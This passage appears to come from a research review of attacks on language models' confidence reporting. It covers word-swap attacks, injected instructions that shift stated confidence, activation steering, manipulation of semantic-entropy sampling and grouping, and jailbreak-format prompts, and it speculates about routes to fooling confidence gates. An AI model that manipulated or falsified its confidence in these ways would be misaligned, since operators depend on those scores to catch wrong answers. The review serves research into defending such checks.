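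The remaining two defences try to block suspicious prompts. One blocks text that a language model rates as too improbable, with the threshold set to let every normal prompt through. In eight of nine settings, it missed more than half of the prompts where the phrase had lowered the model's confidence. The other blocks text it classifies as meaningless. It also missed most of these prompts in eight of nine settings, and in one setting it blocked 12% of normal prompts. Both look for unnatural writing, which the natural sentences were designed to avoid.

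Changing how the model reports its confidence didn't help much either. Confidence still fell when the model chose a phrase such as "fairly certain" instead of a number, and when a separate prompt asked how likely the answer was to be right. Llama-3-8B was less robust with the separate prompt than when it gave its answer and confidence together.

### Using stated confidence to change the answer

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, used the same feedback for the opposite aim, to make language models misclassify text. An attacker who sees only the final label learns nothing from a change that doesn't alter it, and so has to search almost blindly. If the model also states its confidence, the attacker can take a fall as a sign that the change was a step in the right direction.

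In one attack, the attacker asks the model for several guesses, then asks it to rate its confidence in each on a five-level scale from "lowest" to "highest". A formula combines the guesses and ratings into a probability for each class. The attacker replaces up to five words with synonyms, keeping each replacement that lowers the probability of the current class, until the label changes.

The table compares the method with the best rival that saw only labels. It gives the share of correct classifications that each attack overturned.

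| Model | Task | Best label-only attack | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | News topics | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Film reviews | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | News topics | 26.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Successful attacks also tended to need fewer queries. On film reviews, attacks on Llama-3-8B took about 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack, the strongest label-only rival in that test. The confidence scores were useful feedback even though they were far from perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.65 on StrategyQA.

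Formento and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if it lowers the model's confidence without changing the label, although this is the result an answer-preserving attacker wants. In one of their examples, the model initially gave a favourable film review a 0.13 probability of being negative. Replacing one word raised this to 0.33, which left the label positive but lowered the model's confidence in it from 0.87 to 0.67. An answer-preserving attacker could have stopped there, but replacing a second word raised the probability to 0.78 and changed the label.

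Different scores largely explain why this worked when Obadinma and Zhu found only a loose connection between stated confidence and answers. Formento's probabilities cover all the classes and add up to one, so lowering one class's probability must raise the others, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. This ties confidence to the answer, as a token-probability score does. A single stated percentage for the chosen answer doesn't show which alternative is becoming more likely.

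Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, also use stated confidence to guide attacks on answers, based on how it varies with the wording of the prompt. Asking a model to state its confidence may also make its answers easier to change. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, exposed six models to several rounds of persuasive false arguments and found that the models generally abandoned correct answers sooner when asked for their confidence. The persuader didn't use the stated confidence as feedback, so the request itself seems to have made the difference.

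## Instructions, tone and internal steering that change stated confidence

Searching for a phrase or typo that lowers a model's stated confidence can take from a few queries to tens of thousands, and the prompts found this way typically lowered it by about ten points or less. A plain instruction can lower it by fifty points without any search.

### Asking for a different number

Obadinma and Zhu tested twelve short phrases on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Five were first-person statements of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% confidence, four were requests for a low, high, moderate or random score, and three were instructions to be overconfident, underconfident or uncertain. The researchers added each phrase to the user's question in one test and to the system prompt in another.

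When the models gave only an answer and a percentage, they largely repeated the number in the question. After statements of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Llama's average stated confidence was 33%, 52%, 75% and 98%, and GPT-3.5's was 32%, 53%, 75% and 100%. Without such a statement, the averages were about 87% and 95%, respectively. A statement of 0% had less effect on GPT-3.5, which still averaged 69%.

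The phrase asking for a low score lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than any other. The table shows the average drop, followed by the share of originally correct and originally wrong answers that changed.

| How the model is asked | Fall, request in question | Correct / wrong answers changed | Fall, request in system prompt | Correct / wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 62.5 points | 15.2% / 36.0% | 29.0 points | 5.6% / 16.2% |
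| Chain-of-thought | 48.7 points | 7.3% / 31.6% | 21.0 points | 1.6% / 22.7% |
| Multi-step | 43.8 points | 6.7% / 36.9% | 19.0 points | 36.8% / 40.6% |
| Self-consistency | 52.7 points | 4.5% / 42.6% | 14.8 points | 6.3% / 23.6% |

Most of the correct answers stayed the same, apart from one unexplained outlier with the multi-step method. The changes that did occur may have had little to do with confidence. With chain-of-thought prompting, the statement of 0% confidence raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence by only 1.4 points, yet 6.4% of the correct answers and 26.7% of the wrong ones changed, nearly as many as after the request for a low score. Adding almost any sentence to a question may change answers that were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

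Llama's results are harder to use. Averaged over all the phrases in the question, 72.1% of its correct answers changed, but the chain-of-thought part of that average again comes from only 11 correct answers. In the direct method, asking for a low score cut average confidence from 86.8% to 25.6% and changed a quarter of the correct answers. This fall may be partly an artefact, because the software recorded 25% when it found no number in a reply to a four-option question.

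The phrases could also create false confidence. Those that raised stated confidence typically did so by only six or seven points. The rise was larger for GPT-3.5 with the multi-step method, which had more room because it started at about 69%. The statement of 100% confidence raised it to 97.4%. The same statement changed 16.3% of the correct answers and 39.4% of the wrong ones, so about three in five wrong answers stayed the same but with much higher stated confidence.

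Adding a phrase to the system prompt had less effect than adding one to the question, particularly on GPT-3.5. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that the models mostly ignored the phrase in the system prompt because it wasn't central to the task. Their word-level edits, however, did more damage in the system prompt than in the question, probably because they garbled the instructions for reporting confidence, which an added phrase leaves intact.

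### Cautious and confident prompts used together

The same sensitivity has a benign use. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, put each question to a model five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident". They then combine the five stated scores into one. If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ of the five answers agree with the most common one, the combined confidence is

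$$c = \mu \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \times \kappa_{\text{ans}}$$

Suppose the five scores are 0.40, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the middle factor is about 0.77 and the combined confidence is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.8, or 0.47. If the model gave the same answer with a score of 0.77 all five times, the combined confidence would be 0.77. The idea is that confidence is better founded if it stays high when the model is told to be cautious.

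For example, on a set of counting problems, GPT-3.5 gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. With the "very cautious" instruction, answers that still got 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those that got 10% were right about 10% of the time. So the instruction lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, which improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the calibration. Zhou and colleagues report that, across seven benchmarks and three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4), the full method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 39.8% and improved AUROC by up to 43.3%.

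SteerConf treats disagreement between the five answers as a sign of doubt and uses the combined score to choose which of them to return. The final answer can therefore differ from the one the model gives to an ordinary prompt.

The counting example also suggests that an attacker who tells a model to be cautious may improve the ranking of its answers while pushing good ones below a gate's threshold. An operator who then reset the threshold would be better off than before the attack. Combining five prompts is a weak defence, because an instruction hidden in the question would be present in all five. If it made the five scores differ more, the formula would lower the result even with the mean unchanged.

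### Approval, criticism and irrelevant text

Text that doesn't mention confidence can also change a model's stated confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, put short remarks before the task. Some praised the model's previous answers, some insulted them, and some were unrelated nonsense. They tested three remarks of each type on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight classification tasks. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The last column gives the correlation between this rating and the probability of the chosen answer, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

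| Added text | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to report the model's own probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Approval, criticism and irrelevant text each raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities, and all of these differences from prompts with no remark were statistically significant. Irrelevant text raised average confidence slightly more than criticism did, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having extra text in the prompt. Only approval stood out, raising confidence by about 0.15 points more than irrelevant text, but the significance tests did not compare the remarks with each other. The evidence that tone matters is therefore weaker than the evidence that extra text does.

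This is a weak attack, since the largest rise is under four points on a 100-point scale, much less than a direct request can achieve. The weaker correlation is more concerning because it means the scores moved by different amounts on different questions. However, the results don't show whether the answers stayed the same under the remarks, and some of the drop in correlation may come from changes in the token probabilities.

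Explicitly instructing the models to report their own probabilities made no significant difference (last row of the table), which matters for defence. These models can lower their stated confidence when asked, because that only requires writing a low number, but they evidently can't give an accurate one on demand.

Zhang's group also found that example scores in a prompt influence the models' ratings. A very high example pushed the ratings towards 8 to 10 and reduced the variation between questions. Someone who supplies a worked example could therefore inflate the scores with a number that looks like formatting.

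### Where the stated number is formed

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives some idea of why a model's stated confidence is so easy to change. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Researchers can overwrite or adjust the activations at one token and one layer and see how the output changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence category. Because the answer was already in the prompt, none of their interventions could change it.

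They used activation steering, computing a direction in the activations that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones and then pushing the activations along it. This changed the stated confidence when applied at the line break after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and at the colon just before the stated category, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token immediately before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word. The order of the layers suggests that the model rates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the rating at the line break, and retrieves it when it has to state a category.

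In a more direct test of this, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question on which the model was unsure into one on which it was sure. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer did not change. Copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the line-break activations seem to hold information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer.

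The stored rating also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone, so stated confidence does not simply restate those probabilities. This fits the weak correlations that Zhang's group measured, which averaged 0.135 over individual questions in their main tests of 30 models.

### Components that inflate it

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with the right answer in its place. They then took the cases where the model was much less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one, and traced which components were responsible for the difference.

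Confidence was measured as the average logit of a set of high numbers minus that of a set of low numbers, just before the model writes its rating. A small network of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of this gap. Cutting its 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the gap. Largely the same components appeared on all three sets of questions, so they seem to be part of how the model states confidence in general, not specific to one subject.

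Zhao's group then estimated the direction in which these components push the rating and subtracted a multiple of it. On one set of questions, this lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to as little as 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The answers couldn't change because the models had finished them before the intervention began.

At a steering strength of 0.5, Llama had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.146. At 0.6, the ECE reached its best value, 0.020, but the Brier score worsened to 0.161. Because the answers were fixed, this means the confidence scores matched accuracy better on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

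Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the model's commitment to an answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct, while Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation. These accounts may be compatible, since Zhao's group selected cases of misplaced confidence in much smaller models and regards the components as only part of a wider system. A model could form a partly informative rating and then add a general upward bias. Gemma's rating was informative but far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.71.

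### Adding a direction to the activations

How far steering can move the number is clearest in Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They put the same questions to a model under eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence. For each question they subtracted the average activations of the low-confidence replies from those of the high-confidence ones, and then averaged the differences over all questions to get a vector $v$. To steer the model, they change its activations $h$ at one layer to

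$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ raises stated confidence and a negative one lowers it. The table shows the average stated confidence, in percent, on competition mathematics (MATH) and on the TruthfulQA test of misconceptions.

| Model | Questions | $\alpha = -0.75$ | No steering | $\alpha = 0.75$ |
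|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B | TruthfulQA | 24.0 | 54.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 38.7 | 51.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |

Average stated confidence rose fairly steadily with $\alpha$ in most cases, though Qwen's barely moved on TruthfulQA. A vector computed only from mathematics questions also worked on trivia and general knowledge. The models in the table are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, but their vectors also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. The tuned version of Llama normally stated 87.8% confidence, and steering moved this between 11.4% and 95.8%. Most of the fall came in a single step, from 85.8% at $\alpha = -0.25$ to 39.2% at $\alpha = -0.5$.

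These interventions are large. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three-quarters as long as a typical activation. They also require white-box access, so a company that runs its own model could carry them out, but an ordinary user of a commercial service couldn't. Someone who publishes a modified model might be able to build a similar shift into it. All three interpretability studies used steering to understand or improve confidence, but reversing the sign of a vector that corrects inflated scores can inflate accurate ones.

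### How separate the answer and the number are

In the experiments in the table, the models only said how confident they would be of answering correctly and gave no answer, so there was none to preserve. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, accuracy fell as they pushed confidence further. Whether stated confidence can be changed without affecting the answer therefore depends on how the system asks for them.

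Their geometric evidence is similarly mixed. They trained one probe to predict accuracy from the activations and another to predict stated confidence, and the probes used almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.) But when they computed the directions from differences between averages, the cosine was 0.26 for models that only rated themselves and −0.63 for models that also solved the problem. The directions are therefore not simply perpendicular, although none of these figures is evidence that stated confidence and accuracy are one signal.

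The dependence runs from the answer to the number. When Kumaran's group replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, stated confidence fell to the lowest category, so the model does use the answer to form its rating. The reverse influence is impossible if the number comes after the answer, because a language model computes each token only from the text before it. What an attacker can do therefore depends on where the injected text appears. As before, the probability of a reply splits into one factor for the answer $a$ and one for the stated confidence $c$. An instruction $I$ injected before the answer affects both factors. If it arrives only after the answer, the first factor depends on the question $X$ alone:

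$$p(a, c \mid X, I) = p(a \mid X)\; p(c \mid X, a, I)$$

In the second case, the attack preserves the answer automatically. This could happen in a system that asks for an answer and a confidence rating in separate requests, if the attacker's text gets into only the second request. All of Obadinma and Zhu's phrases came before the answer, which is why some of the answers changed along with the scores.

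### Innocent rewording and injected instructions

Stated confidence can stay fairly consistent when the request for it is reworded. Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 100 factual questions with two versions of the request. One asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score in that range. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude. With web search on, it was 0.84 and 0.86. Both models are much more capable than those in the other prompt experiments, and their scores were clearly not arbitrary.

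The result is limited, partly because correlation ignores uniform shifts in the scores, which are enough to defeat a gate with a fixed threshold. A correlation of 0.85 also leaves more than a quarter of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other, and the test covered only one pair of wordings with the same meaning.

Kale's two prompts are different wordings of a request for an honest rating, so a stable model should give similar scores under both. An injected instruction to report a low score changes the task, and a model that obeys it is following instructions correctly. Stability under rewording is therefore no evidence of resistance to injected instructions. Better instruction-following could even make a model easier to manipulate, unless the model also distinguishes the operator's instructions from other text in the prompt.

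That distinction matters most when the model reads documents or tool output, which outsiders may have written. None of the phrase or tone experiments put the text in either place. Moving a phrase from the question to the system prompt more than halved its effect on GPT-3.5, so we can't assume the experiments' results also apply to text in a retrieved web page.

Kale's main experiment shows that ordinary retrieval, with no planted instructions, affects calibration. With web search available, GPT-5's accuracy on questions about past facts rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8% and ECE from 0.08 to 0.21. Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation if the accuracy and ECE figures cover the same questions. With 90.7% of GPT-5's answers right, overconfidence can add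 at most 0.093 to its ECE, and the rest would have to come from underconfidence in right answers. Because search also changed many of the answers, the experiment doesn't isolate an effect on confidence. A test that isolates this effect would have to give a model the same document with and without a sentence about confidence, and count only the questions whose answers stayed the same.

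## Semantic entropy and agreement between samples under manipulation

A short instruction can change the confidence a model states, but agreement between samples is harder to fake. An attacker has to change which answers the model tends to give over many runs, or how the operator's software compares those answers.

### From ten samples to one number

The simplest score of this kind comes from self-consistency, the practice of asking a question $K$ times and returning the most common answer. If $n_y$ of the samples give the answer $y$, the confidence is

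$$c = \max_y \frac{n_y}{K}$$

This score ignores how the remaining answers are spread. If six of ten samples agree, confidence is 0.6 whether the other four share one answer or give four different ones. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, takes the whole spread into account. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
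2. **Group.** A second, smaller model compares the answers for entailment. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever the first one is. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The usual procedure takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. **Take the entropy.** If group $C_k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ samples, its share is $p(C_k) = n_k/N$, and

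$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k} p(C_k) \ln p(C_k)$$

High semantic entropy means the model is uncertain. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) explains that the standard version weights each group of answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them. The version above only counts answers, so it also works on a service that doesn't reveal probabilities.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The terms −p ln p for the three answers are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which sum to a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. The table shows how this value can change.

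| What happens | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Two groups remain because more samples say Canberra | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| The grouping model splits the Canberra answers in half | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 |
| The grouping model puts Canberra and Sydney together | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

In the second row the samples changed, but the majority answer is still Canberra. In the last two rows all ten answers are unchanged, and only the comparison went wrong. The operator sees 0.33 in two of the cases and can't tell from the number which one occurred.

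Keeping the majority answer fixed restricts semantic entropy very little. If Canberra remains the most common answer among ten samples, the entropy can be anywhere from zero, when all ten answers agree, to 2.16, when two answers are Canberra and the other eight all differ. The maximum for ten samples is 2.30.

Many systems return an answer generated separately from the samples used to measure confidence, rather than the majority answer among those samples. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the model writes one answer with almost no randomness and then nine more with a lot of it, and the software uses the nine only to compute the confidence score. Changing the nine samples or how they are grouped therefore doesn't change the answer.

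### Interfering with the samples or the grouping

The sampling temperature directly controls how much the sampled answers vary. The service applies temperature scaling as the model draws each token, so a low temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely answer. If the three cities were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, halving the temperature would lower the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59, and doubling it would raise the entropy to 1.04. Canberra would be the most likely answer at all three temperatures. Whoever configures the service can therefore change the score without changing an answer that the model generates separately. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. As the temperature rose, the share of questions on which all samples formed one group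 fell from 89% to 79%.

The score also varies by chance. If a model says Melbourne 10% of the time, about 35% of sets of ten samples won't include it, and the entropy is then at most 0.69 instead of about 0.90. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the count-based version tends to underestimate the true value when there are few samples. A fair test of a prompt that seems to lower semantic entropy therefore needs new samples.

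The grouping step makes mistakes even without an attack. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language models grouped answers to short factual questions with about 94% accuracy. Most errors separated wordy refusals that meant the same thing. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. On two sets of trivia questions, this model also lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based score by 1.1 to 2.6 points compared with matching the text. Grouping by meaning handles paraphrases, but the operator then relies on a second model to group answers correctly.

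Semantic entropy can miss uncertainty when the method for grouping answers overlooks small but important differences. Pawar's group represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from pictures of handwritten cheques, one wrong digit made an answer wrong but barely changed the list. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 on this task, no better than guessing. A related score that keeps the degree of similarity between answers reached 0.774 on the same samples. On summaries of financial texts, the figures were 0.492 and 0.750. In both cases, the samples contained signs of uncertainty that the grouping discarded. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, however, the related score helped much less on the cheques and not at all on the summaries.

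An attacker could reach the grouping model in at least two ways. First, the entailment check in Li and colleagues' procedure reads the question together with the two answers, so text that an attacker adds to the question reaches both the grouping model and the language model. Second, the grouping model is often a small, public text classifier, such as the published entailment model that Bakman and colleagues use. An attacker could download it and test wordings against it in private, or publish a tampered copy. Because the grouping procedure compares each new answer with only one member of a group, one wrong entailment result can put an answer in the wrong group, and if that answer starts a new group, later answers may join it.

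These routes are speculative. No published attack seems to target semantic entropy or its grouping model directly, and the evidence on manipulated agreement comes mainly from studies with other aims. The closest attack is the backdoor that Zeng and colleagues planted for multiple-choice questions. It makes the model give the options nearly equal probabilities, so samples would disagree, but the most common answer among ten samples would often differ from the original answer. Making samples disagree therefore risks changing the majority answer, which usually stays the same when an attack makes samples more alike.

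### A prompt that tells the model to be confident

Bakman and colleagues come nearest to testing sampling-based scores against a hostile prompt. They compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini:

- **Seven use token probabilities.** Semantic entropy is among them, because they use the version that weights groups by probability.
- **Seven measure how similar the sampled answers are.** None of these needs token probabilities.
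- **Three read the model's internal activations or attention.** Only Llama allowed this.
- **Two ask the model itself.** One requests a stated confidence, and the other uses the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked to judge its answer.

They added text in front of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For Llama, the text was a short instruction to answer with conviction and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automated search to find a more damaging prompt. A language model proposed a prompt, they tested it on 150 trivia questions, and the language model used the results to propose the next one. After 15 rounds, they kept the most damaging prompt, which told GPT-4o-mini to present every answer as certain, whether or not it was accurate.

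The measure of damage was the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how accuracy improves among the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded. A ratio of 1 means the score ranks answers in the best possible order for discarding, and 0 means it does no better than random. The prompts lowered the ratio for many scores, and on GPT-4o-mini they lowered it most for the probability-based ones. The ratio fell less for scores based on similarity between samples, even though two of the three scores targeted in the search for a damaging prompt were similarity-based.

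This is likely because an instruction about tone changes how the model phrases an answer more than which answer it gives. "Canberra" and "It is definitely Canberra" mean the same thing, so comparing their meanings shows no change, but their token probabilities can differ a lot.

The advantage doesn't extend to semantic entropy, which Bakman's group counts among the probability-based scores. Semantic entropy groups samples that agree in meaning and weights each group by token probabilities, so a prompt that changes those probabilities can change the score even if the groups stay the same. The size of the change is uncertain because the study shows the results under hostile prompts as bar charts without printed values. The search for those prompts didn't target semantic entropy, and a prompt chosen to distort it might have a larger effect.

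It is also unclear whether the answers stayed the same. The researchers instructed the searching model to find prompts that would leave accuracy unchanged and make the target model doubtful when right and confident when wrong. They reported each prompt's accuracy back to the searching model, but they say they chose the final prompt by how much it damaged the scores, and they don't publish accuracy before and after. Their formal definition requires the altered question to have the same correct answers as the original, but doesn't require the model's answers to stay the same.

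The study's grading also raises doubt because it excluded questions that the model declined to answer. A prompt that forbids hesitation may turn refusals into guesses, which would add difficult questions to the second measurement. The ratio could then fall even if the model's confidence in its original answers hadn't changed. The study is good evidence that a general instruction can make confidence scores less useful, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack that leaves answers unchanged.

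Three earlier questions and answers in the same conversation had almost no negative effect on most scores, and neither did one or two random typing errors. The result for typing errors doesn't contradict Obadinma and Zhu, who searched for edits that lowered stated confidence and kept only those.

The printed figures for semantic entropy come from a different test, which checks whether a threshold still works when the questions change. For example, an operator who wants to catch 80% of wrong answers might choose a threshold that does so on old questions. If the same threshold catches 70% on new questions, the error is 0.10. The table gives this error averaged over all possible targets, for Llama-3-8B answering TriviaQA questions.

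| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On other trivia (NaturalQA) | On mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Eccentricity (similarity between samples) | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Kernel language entropy (similarity between samples) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
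| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Semantic entropy was among the three most stable scores, with errors of 0.060, 0.029 and 0.045 for GPT-4o-mini. Threshold stability matters because an attack that shifts every answer's score equally can make a fixed threshold unreliable without changing the rejection ratio or AUROC, which depend only on the order of the scores. Bakman and colleagues didn't measure how well their thresholds worked under the hostile prompts.

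They also found that combining scores works better than using any one alone. On trivia questions with GPT-4o-mini, the best single score had a rejection ratio of 0.77, while a plain average of all the scores reached 0.83. They used 100 labelled questions to put the scores on a common scale before averaging. An attacker would have to move several scores at once to defeat this average, but the average was tested only on normal prompts.

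### Prompt formats that scatter the answers

*Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that a prompt can change agreement between samples, though its aim was to improve calibration. It covers reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for good results, but it also tends to make them give the same answer every time, even when they are wrong. The researchers wanted to restore some of the lost variety without retraining the models.

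Their theory starts from a standard formula for what such training produces. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model wrote reasoning $t$ for question $x$ before the training, and $R(x,t)$ is the reward, the trained model's probability is

$$\pi_\beta(t \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\beta(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,t)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_\beta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A small $\beta$ means that the reward dominates, and a large one keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

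Suppose the earlier model gave three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and reasoning earns a reward of 1 if it leads to the first answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model gives the first answer a probability of 0.88 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.73 with $\beta = 1$. The first answer is the most likely in both cases, but the samples agree less with $\beta = 1$.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is its average confidence minus its accuracy. A moderate increase in $\beta$ lowers confidence, and accuracy stays the same as long as the top answer does, so the error shrinks. Biéchy's group prove this for a large number of samples. A change that creates doubt but preserves answers can therefore improve the calibration of an overconfident model. The same change would harm the calibration of a model whose confidence was already right.

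A user of a commercial model can't change $\beta$, so the researchers looked for changes to the prompt that might have a similar effect. They borrowed three kinds of alteration from jailbreaks and applied them only to harmless questions. Each was meant to change how the question was presented but not its content. The tests covered four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and three sets of questions, with ten samples per question. They measured confidence as the share of samples that gave the majority answer. The table compares each alteration with repeating the plain question.

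| Alteration | Entropy of the answers | Similarity of the reasoning | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +11.8% | −3.5% | −2.9% | −0.1 points |
| B | +64.6% | −14.6% | −15.8% | −1.7 points |
| C | +47.7% | −28.0% | −13.8% | −0.8 points |

The figures are averages over the models and question sets, but the similarity column excludes GPT-5.6 Luna because its reasoning isn't visible. All three alterations made the answers vary more, and the two that increased variation most also improved calibration most. Alteration B lowered the ECE by an average of 15.8%, or 0.068 in absolute terms. If the models were overconfident throughout, as assumed in the theory, average agreement must have fallen by about 8.5 points, the improvement in ECE plus the small loss of accuracy.

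Rewording the question had much less effect than changing the format, because the reasoning models tended to settle on the same answer however the question was phrased. A rival method that paraphrases each question lowered the ECE by only 3.1%, and across 36 comparisons it produced three significant improvements and three significant deteriorations.

No alteration caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. This is better evidence that the answers stayed the same than Bakman's study provides, but total accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. An alteration that makes the samples disagree more is likely to change some majority answers, particularly where the vote was already close.

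An attacker with the opposite aim could use such an alteration to push correct answers below a gate's threshold. One result suggests that this would work poorly on easy questions. On GSM8K, where all four models were about 95% accurate, the alterations didn't significantly worsen accuracy or ECE, but a comparison method that added random noise did. The false doubt would therefore fall mostly on harder questions, where many answers are wrong anyway. The researchers expect providers to block particular jailbreaks over time, which would hinder the benign use as much as the hostile one.

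### Training that changes how samples vary

Someone who can fine-tune a model can permanently change how much its answers vary between samples, as Li and colleagues did to expose repeated errors. When they asked Llama-3-8B reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD ten times each, about 12% of its false answers were identical in all ten runs.

Two kinds of training raised semantic entropy, more on false answers than on true ones, although neither trained the model to give answers with different meanings. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from several correct answers to each question, worded differently but with the same meaning. In preference training, it learned to prefer a set of differently worded answers to a set of near copies. A model that has learned the answer to a question can vary its wording without changing the meaning, but if it hasn't, varying the wording may also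 change the answer.

With the threshold set so that 80% of true answers passed, the share of false answers that also passed fell after supervised fine-tuning from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. The next table shows how both methods affected accuracy and the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy before | After supervised | After preference | AUROC before | After supervised | After preference |
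|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 0.745 | 0.770 | 0.761 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.816 |
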